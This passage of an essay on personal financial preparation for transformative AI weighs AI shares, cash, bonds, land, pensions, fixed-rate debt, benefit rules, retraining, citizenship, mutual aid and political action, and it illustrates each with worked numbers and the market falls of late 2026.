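| 1.0% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1.0% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI makes investors pay twice as much for AI shares as they otherwise would, because the shares pay out most when their owners are worst off. The chance of extinction lowers the price, because investors would not be alive to receive the payouts.

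AI shares can insure against the leap, but buyers pay for that insurance through lower returns in years when it does not happen. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of the leap, Chen's prices imply that AI shares return about 5.8 per cent in such a year and other shares about 9.7 per cent. If the price of AI shares already reflects their value as insurance, a worried worker who buys them now is paying the full premium.

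The protection is also incomplete, because the public cannot buy into every company that might profit from AI. Founders and early investors hold much of the industry privately, and some of the companies that will displace workers do not exist yet. The savings needed are large too. If the accounts clerk from earlier sections had to take a job paying $15,000 a year less, and AI shares tripled at the same time, the gain on $7,500 of them would make up for one year's loss. Making up for ten years would take $75,000 of shares, a year and a half of the clerk's old salary.

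Taxes and transfers could do far more. Chen considers a leap that multiplies output by ten but cuts households' share to a twentieth of its former level, halving their consumption. A 30 per cent tax on AI owners' consumption, paid out to households, would raise household consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27 per cent of the revenue were wasted. AI shares are therefore most useful to people who doubt that their government would collect such a tax and distribute the revenue.

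### The falls of late 2026

AI shares can lose value while AI is advancing quickly. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 5.5 per cent and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026). Investors were worried about interest rates, debt and possible limits on data centres. Shares in AMD, another chipmaker, fell by more than 10 per cent even though it had reported that week that its data-centre sales had more than doubled.

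Shares in a single company carry further risks. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Rally Hits A Wall* reports that Nvidia's shares jumped 31.5 per cent on 23 November after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and fell 6 per cent early the next day. By the morning of 4 December they had dropped to about $139, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Someone who bought at the close on 23 November had lost about 16 per cent by then, while someone who bought one trading day earlier had gained about 10 per cent, a difference that had little to do with whether AI would replace accounts clerks.

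Anthropic's shares first fell below their $83 offering price on 24 November, the week after the company sold them to the public, and lost another 9 per cent the next day to just under $75, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026).

Other assets gave mixed protection. On 25 November, the largest Nasdaq companies fell by more than 4 per cent, while the main European index fell by only 0.5 per cent. South Korea's main index fell by 6 per cent because two chipmakers make up about half of it, so a fund that tracks a whole country's market can still be largely a bet on AI. Investors also moved into US government bonds that day, which pushed the ten-year yield down to 4.82 per cent and raised the price of existing bonds. But by 4 December, when chip shares fell again, the yield had risen to 5.04 per cent and those bonds had lost nearly 2 per cent of their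 value. Higher interest rates were one cause of the fall in AI shares, and they also lowered bond prices.

A saver can be right about a technology and still pay too much for the companies that build it. The Nasdaq lost almost four-fifths of its value between 2000 and 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak, even though the internet did change the economy in that time.

### How each kind of savings could fail

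| Savings | Inflation | Government default | Seizure or special taxes | Market crash | Losing a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured bank deposit | Loses value unless interest keeps up | Banks may freeze withdrawals | Easy to tax or freeze | Keeps its value | Available at once |
| Government bonds | Fixed payments lose value; inflation-linked ones keep pace | Direct loss | The state can change the terms | Short-term bonds hold steady; long-term ones fall if rates rise | Owner can sell within days |
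| Broad mix of shares | Some protection over several years | Indirect loss | Higher taxes more likely than seizure | Can halve | Owner may have to sell at a low price |
| AI shares | Some protection | Indirect loss | An obvious target | Can fall furthest | May rise if AI firms profit from the lay-offs |
| Land or a home | Usually good protection | Indirect loss | Easy to tax, impossible to move | Slow and costly to sell | Saves rent but pays no bills |
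| State pension | Rises with prices in the United States | The state may cut it | The state can change it by law | No direct effect | Usually pays nothing before old age |
| Private pension invested in shares | As for shares | Indirect loss | A visible pool of money | As for shares | Early withdrawal often costs a penalty |

Losing a job is the most likely of these events for most workers, and cash is the best protection against it. Suppose the clerk spends $3,000 a month and receives the average unemployment benefit of $469 a week for 26 weeks. With $20,000 in the bank, the clerk could go on for nearly 11 months. If that money were in shares that had fallen by 40 per cent, the clerk could go on for only about eight months. With the full $20,000 and a year of benefits, which Senator Wyden's bill would allow when unemployment is high, the clerk could last almost 15 months. A cut in benefits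 would make the savings run out sooner.

Holding more than a year or so of spending in cash is riskier, because inflation and capped interest rates have cost small savers dearly in the past. Cash does very well in one AI scenario, where AI companies compete so hard that prices fall. If prices fell by 10 per cent, as in RAND's competitive case, $10,000 would buy what about $11,100 had bought before. AI companies would then earn little, so their shares would fail as insurance just when workers were losing their jobs.

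**Government bonds.** If expectations of AI push up interest rates, long-term bonds will lose much more value than short-term ones. Suppose ten-year rates rose from 5 to 12 per cent, roughly the long-term rate in Maresca's model. A bond that paid everything at the end of ten years would lose almost half its price. A three-month bond would lose less than 2 per cent, and its owner could soon lend again at the higher rate. Inflation-linked bonds protect against rising prices but not against this loss, and repayment still depends on a government that might be short of money.

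**Shares.** People who own a broad mix of shares do not have to guess which companies will profit. AI could benefit firms that use it as much as the firms that sell it, particularly if it became cheap. In Chen's model, the dividends of ordinary companies also rise after the leap. Most broad funds already hold a good deal of the AI industry, as the Korean index showed, so their owners have some of the insurance without buying more. Extra AI shares are riskiest for people who work in the industry, because an engineer at a chip company, for example, could lose a job and savings in the same slump.

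Shareholders depend on the law to protect their ownership, and people disagree about whether it would still do so if most people had no wages. AI companies are also the part of the stock market most likely to face a special tax, or a transfer of shares to the public like the one Senator Sanders has proposed. Owning shares in several industries and countries limits the damage one government can do, though foreign assets can be frozen or hit by sanctions.

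**Land.** The supply of land is fixed, so many people expect it to hold its value when AI makes other things cheap. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Todd divides land into two markets. Rural land would be worth whatever solar power or robot factories could earn on it, while a flat in central Paris would become a luxury that rich people competed for. But city prices could fall if cheap transport and the end of office work let people move away. A small saver can also rarely buy more than one property.

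A home is more useful as protection against rent. If rents rose while wages fell, an owner with no mortgage would have somewhere to live. The owner would still owe property taxes each year, though, and someone without an income might have to sell to pay them.

**Pensions.** Employers often add to what workers pay into a workplace pension. If an employer adds $50 to each $100, the saver has $150. Withdrawing it early in the United States usually means paying a 10 per cent penalty on top of normal income tax. The penalty leaves $135 before income tax, still more than the $100 the worker paid in. A pension with matching contributions can therefore be worth having even for someone who expects to need the money before retirement, as long as the employer's share belongs to them by the time they leave the job. Without matching, the penalty is a reason to keep some savings elsewhere.

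### Borrowing at a fixed rate

Todd suggests that long-term debt at a fixed interest rate could pay off in an AI boom. These borrowers gain from the same inflation and rising interest rates that hurt people who own bonds. After five years of 10 per cent inflation, a fixed mortgage payment of $1,500 a month would be worth about $930 in starting prices. If interest rates rose to 12 per cent, someone with a 6 per cent mortgage could earn more interest on spare cash in a bank than they paid on the same amount of debt.

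Mortgage payments continue when wages stop. A borrower who loses a job and cannot pay may lose the home, perhaps when house prices are low. Falling prices and wages also make debt harder to repay. If both fell by 10 per cent, the $1,500 payment would be as hard to make as one of about $1,670 is now. Someone who borrowed to buy AI shares could lose a job just as the shares fell, and would still owe the debt.

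Long-term fixed-rate debt is also harder to get in some countries. Americans can usually fix a mortgage for 30 years and replace it with a cheaper one if rates fall. In Britain most fixed rates last between two and five years, after which the borrower would have to pay the rates lenders charge at that time. This kind of debt makes most sense for people with secure incomes or enough cash to keep up payments for a year or two, and least sense for those whose jobs AI is most likely to take.

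### People with little to save

Much of this debate is irrelevant to people who have no money left at the end of the month. Only 55 per cent of American adults have three months' expenses saved, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings, according to the Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which poor households that lose wages cut their spending sharply because they have little saved and cannot borrow. The paper also cites figures showing that jobs highly exposed to AI pay about $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. Many people at greatest risk could therefore build up some savings now, but a clerk or call-centre worker on lower pay may not be able to.

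For low earners, saving nothing may be the sensible choice. If the person in the example earned 20, the same as the state benefit, instead of 100, and thought there was an even chance of an ordinary future, the best amount to save would be zero. Adding a 10 per cent chance of a future without benefits, as in the fourth row of the table, would raise it to about 4, or a fifth of their income. Few people on that income could save that much. Because they depend on the benefit, they have more to gain from a law that protects it than from any investment.

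Small sums still help. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations that are cheap, useful in many situations and do not depend on guessing what will happen. A few hundred pounds in the bank meets the same criteria, since it could cover the wait for a first benefit payment or a repair to a car needed for work. Paying off $500 of credit-card debt at 20 per cent interest saves $100 a year without risk, a better return than almost any investment offers.

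Benefit rules can penalise saving. Supplemental Security Income, the American scheme for poor people who are old or disabled, is not available to a single person with more than $2,000 in countable savings. In Britain, savings above £6,000 reduce Universal Credit, and savings of £16,000 normally end it. Some assets, such as the home a person lives in, do not count, so someone who expects to need these benefits has reason to check the rules before building up a reserve.

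## What individuals can do besides saving

A worker whose job AI replaces may need help for longer than an emergency fund lasts. Other preparations cost little or no money, but each guards against a particular failure. Good records, for example, help when an agency pays late but not when a country has stopped paying benefits.

| Preparation | What it guards against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
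| Complete records | Late or wrongly refused benefits | The agency has no money to pay |
| Adaptable skills | Losing a particular job | AI learns the new skill too |
| A second income in a different field | One earner losing a job | Both fields shrink together |
| Citizenship of a country that shares AI income | A weak national safety net | The country changes who qualifies |
| Family, neighbours and local associations | The failure of formal aid | Everyone needs help at once |
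| Voting, unions and campaigning | Cuts to public support | Too few people take part |

### Records

People who claim benefits may have to prove their identity, their past wages and the reason they left their job. Payslips, tax returns, dismissal letters and old benefit decisions cost almost nothing to keep. Old payslips could have helped many Australians disprove their Robodebt bills, and up-to-date contact details could have helped people in Michigan who never saw the fraud questionnaire.

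People can avoid losing some benefits by checking their earnings records and applying promptly. Americans normally have three years, three months and 15 days after the end of a year to correct that year's wages in their Social Security record. The pension depends on a worker's 35 highest-earning years, so a missing year can lower it for life. Unemployment benefits usually start from the week someone applies, so at the average rate, a person who applies three weeks late and finds work before their benefits run out loses about $1,400.

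*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends copying irreplaceable files to drives kept off the internet, because AI makes it more likely that a cyberattack will destroy data stored online. Levin has family photos and unfinished novels in mind, but the advice applies equally to payslips. A second copy at a relative's home would survive a fire at one's own. Like most cheap preparations, these copies would be useless if AI killed everyone, but they would help in a bad future that people survived, or after an ordinary lay-off.

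### Skills and a second income

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, argues that AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Todd therefore suggests working either as close to AI as possible, by improving or deploying it, or as far from it as possible. AI learns fastest where success is easy to measure or where there are many recorded examples. It is slower to learn how to run a business, coordinate long, vaguely defined projects, or do physical work in unpredictable places, as nurses and physiotherapists do. Levin expects the safest jobs to depend on human relationships, and so recommends getting to know many people and earning their trust.

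None of this protects a career permanently. Todd describes a possible period in which AI directs large numbers of people to build factories, until robots can do the work. Employers could record the workers' movements to train the robots. Todd's more modest aim is for people to stay ahead of automation long enough to earn and save.

Training takes time to pay off. Suppose an accounts clerk gives up a $50,000 salary for two years and spends $20,000 on fees to qualify for a job that pays $15,000 more. The clerk needs eight years in the new job to break even, and AI might take over that job sooner. A clerk whose old job was about to disappear gives up much less, so it may be better to take evening classes now and train full-time after a lay-off. Randomised trials of American programmes that train low-paid workers for a particular local industry have found earnings gains of roughly 12 to 34 per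 cent, but those programmes choose their applicants carefully and rely on employers who are hiring.

A second income helps most when the two jobs face different risks. If each partner has a 10 per cent chance of losing their job in a year, and the risks are unrelated, the chance that both lose their jobs is 1 per cent. For two accounts clerks at the same firm, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. Even when the risks are unrelated, a couple has a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them loses a job, nearly twice a single earner's risk. Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi argued in 2003 that this had made two-income families more fragile, because they took on mortgages that needed both salaries. The second income protects a household only if one salary can cover the fixed bills.

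### Citizenship and residence

Todd also suggests becoming a citizen of the United States or one of its close allies, because a country that controls AI wealth could share out much more of it. Todd expects American voters to insist on this unless an authoritarian government could ignore them. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* similarly expects any basic income to be far lower in countries without major AI companies to tax.

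The size of a country's AI industry is only one thing to consider. Germany has fewer leading AI companies than the United States but a much more generous safety net. Norway's public fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, so Norwegians already have a stake in American AI. If competition made AI cheap, profits would be small everywhere, and a country's willingness to tax and share wealth would matter more than where the companies were based.

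Living in a rich country may not be enough to qualify for state support. Foreigners in Qatar, for example, receive little from the state. In the United States, most new permanent residents must wait five years for the main means-tested federal benefits, and only children who are citizens qualify for the government's $1,000 deposit in the new investment accounts.

Moving to America and becoming a citizen also takes a long time. Citizenship normally requires five years as a permanent resident, or three for someone married to a citizen, and years on a work visa do not count. Some Indian workers wait more than a decade for permanent residence. Todd's guess that someone who arrived on a work visa could apply for citizenship after five to seven years is therefore optimistic. Todd, who is British, is not moving, and calls it too much of a personal sacrifice.

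A cheaper step is to check for an existing claim to a second citizenship. For example, people with a grandparent born in Ireland can usually become Irish citizens, which lets them live and work anywhere in the European Union. A second citizenship can also have drawbacks. India and China do not allow their citizens to hold another nationality, and US citizens generally have to file US tax returns wherever they live.

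Much of this advice is practical only for people who are already fairly secure. Countries give work visas mainly to people with degrees or job offers, and a call-centre worker with no savings cannot stop earning for two years to retrain. Almost everyone can keep records, get to know their neighbours and vote, but these steps do less to replace a lost wage.

### Family and neighbours

Relatives can make up for a lot of lost income by sharing a home. If two households that each pay $1,500 a month in rent move into one of their homes, together they save $18,000 a year, more than the average American receives from 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Neighbours can share childcare, lifts to work and the care of people who are ill.

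Families cannot always replace the state, because much of what they share comes from it. During Greece's debt crisis, about half of households told surveys that a pension was their main source of income, and many pensioners were supporting unemployed children and grandchildren. When the government cut pensions, it also reduced the help pensioners could give their families.

Advice on where to live and when to have children is less settled. Todd favours living outside the big cities because it would be safer in a pandemic or nuclear war, and was glad to have left London early in the Covid pandemic. But someone who moves to the countryside alone may lose the friends and job opportunities that would help in a slump.

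Levin expects fertility medicine to make pregnancy in one's forties routine in the 2030s, and so advises people not to rush into having children. Todd would wait only if having children now or in five years seemed about equally good. Other people who expect transformative AI soon think having children is probably a good idea anyway. Waiting is risky if fertility medicine doesn't improve, because treatment with a woman's own eggs now succeeds much less often after 40.

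### How fraternal societies insured workers

Before the 1930s, many Americans belonged to fraternal societies, which were clubs with local lodges, rituals and elected officers. Members paid dues into a common fund and drew on it in hard times. Beito, in *Charity and Friendly Societies*, estimates that at least a third of men over 19 belonged to one in 1910. By 1920, societies in the main association insured the lives of nine million members for about $9.5 billion, according to *The Rise and Fall of Fraternal Insurance Organizations*. That was a little over $1,000 each, less than a year's wages for most workers.

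Many societies also paid members who were too ill to work or hired a doctor to treat them, and some ran hospitals and orphanages. In 1944, dues of $8.40 a year entitled an adult to 31 days of care, including surgery, at a black fraternal hospital in Mound Bayou, Mississippi, where many of the patients were sharecroppers.

Because members knew one another, lodges could insure people whom commercial companies found risky. Members could tell whether someone was really ill, and anyone who cheated risked losing friends as well as insurance. VCU Libraries' *Reciprocal Aid Fraternalism and Early Social Welfare History* explains that members also felt no shame in claiming, because they had paid in and might be the ones helping next time.

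But the societies' help was often limited. In *Cash Benefits Under Voluntary Disability Insurance*, a review for the new Social Security system, Otey estimated in the late 1930s that perhaps 2 million of the societies' 7 million members had any cover for sickness. The usual payment was $5 a week. Only about half a million wage earners had disability cover through a lodge, and most members were small businessmen or skilled workers. By then membership had been falling for years, so these figures understate what the societies did at their peak.

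The Depression exposed a more basic weakness, because members who lost their jobs could not keep paying dues, and membership plummeted. Beito reports that few societies went bankrupt or reduced benefits, and that they spent more on welfare services per person in 1935 than in 1929. But many of the unemployed lost their insurance just when they needed it. In Chicago, according to *Making a New Deal* (Cohen 2014), working families came to depend on the national government as they had once depended on ethnic institutions and employers.

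Historians disagree about why the fraternal societies declined. Beito (2000), in *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State*, blames medical associations, which punished doctors who worked for lodges, and the growth of public welfare. One society closed its orphanage because public money now supported dependent children. But Emery (2000), in *Fraternal Societies*, a review of Beito's book, points out that sick pay began to decline in the 1890s. The Odd Fellows, one of the largest orders, let the value of their sick pay erode for three decades and stopped requiring lodges to pay it in 1925, ten years before the Social Security Act.

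Beito calls mutual aid "a creature of necessity" and thinks it could revive if people needed it again. The Depression is evidence against relying on such a revival, because lodge membership collapsed when need was greatest. Lodges worked best when members had wages and did not all need help at the same time.

### Why a whole country has to share the risk

Suppose each of 100 workers would need $12,000 to get through six months without a job, and four lose their jobs in a typical year. Anyone who relies on savings alone has to put aside the full $12,000. If the workers form a lodge, the 96 who still have jobs can cover the four by paying $500 each.

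If AI then replaces 40 of the 100, the other 60 would have to pay $8,000 each, and many would leave. This is likely to happen to some lodges because their members often do similar work, which helps them trust one another but also means they lose their jobs at the same time. If the whole country shared the risk and unemployment rose to 10 per cent, each worker would pay about $1,330.

A national scheme can also require everyone to join. In a voluntary one, nurses who felt safe would leave, and the dues would rise for the clerks who stayed. Something close to this happened in Sweden in 2007 and 2008, when the government raised the fees for unemployment insurance funds and linked them more closely to unemployment among each fund's members. The funds, most of which have ties to unions, lost nearly half a million members.

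Even a national scheme would fail if only workers paid for it and AI replaced most of them. If half the workforce were unemployed, each remaining worker would have to pay $12,000. The money would have to come from the owners of the machines. Lodges, families and charities can't tax those owners, so only a government could make them pay.

### Voting, unions and campaigning

One commenter on Levin's list objects that the real problem is who holds power over AI, and that personal checklists do little about it. Levin's view of saving supports part of this objection. In reply to a reader who would rather invest than travel, Levin guesses that most readers, even if they saved as much as possible, could invest only a six- or seven-figure sum before AGI arrived, which would be too little to protect them from people worth over $100 billion if democracy failed.

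Political action suffers from a free-rider problem, because people benefit from a better law whether or not they helped to pass it. Suppose 20 hours of volunteering raises the chance of a 26-week extension of unemployment benefits by one in ten million. For someone certain to need the extension, worth about $12,200, the expected gain is about a tenth of a cent. But if the extension would pay $61 billion to 5 million people, the same 20 hours would produce $6,100 in expected benefits for the whole group. Taxpayers would bear the cost, though the money would matter more to people without wages. Even a little concern for the other recipients might therefore be enough reason to volunteer, though self-interest would not be.

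A volunteer's effort goes further in smaller elections. American states decide how long unemployment benefits last, and the average district for a state's lower house has roughly 60,000 residents, compared with more than 700,000 for a congressional district. A few dozen volunteers can be a large part of a state house campaign.

Unions reduce free-riding by offering benefits only to members, such as legal help in a dispute. In Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Belgium, unions also help run unemployment insurance, and about half of workers or more belong to one, compared with about a tenth in the United States. The main American union federation opposed public unemployment insurance until 1932, partly because it preferred workers to rely on their unions. *Labor Democratizes America, 1935-1939*, from Who Built America?, describes how reformers who had failed to win social insurance a generation earlier,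 including Labor Secretary Frances Perkins, got their chance in the New Deal.

Workers have most to gain from bargaining while employers still need them. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI in writing. A strike would have much less force once a studio could make its films without them. Campaigners for public benefits also have more leverage now than they would if governments came to depend less on workers. The most durable protection would be a law that makes payments automatic, since such payments have continued through shutdowns and long periods without a government.

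### Giving now or later

People with money to spare can also donate, though those who expect transformative AI disagree about when to give. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to donate, argues in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that if AI goes badly there will be nobody to help in 2040, and if it goes well nobody will need help. On this reasoning, both outcomes favour giving to global health charities soon.

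In a reply, Caleb Maresca, who modelled saving as a race, suggests that AI could leave billions of people without work or savings while investments earned high returns, so a donor who waited could give more when the need was greater. Jackson Wagner, in another reply, calls that future too specific to plan around and would spend earlier, while people can still influence how AI changes society. He suggests causes that would be worthwhile even without AI, such as reducing the risk of war or improving democracy. Waiting would make it clearer which causes mattered, but by then many other donors would have noticed them too.

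If a donor invests $1,000 and it grows by 7 per cent a year after inflation, it becomes about $1,970 in ten years. If a dollar did as much good then as now, waiting would be better than giving now only if the chance that the money would still be useful were above 51 per cent. If each dollar did twice as much good during a wave of lay-offs, that threshold would fall to about 25 per cent. However, a later gift cannot replace one that would have prevented a child's death this year, and people who plan to give later may change their minds. Donors who want to hold money back for a crisis can reduce the risk of changing their minds by putting it in a donor-advised fund, because they cannot take it back.
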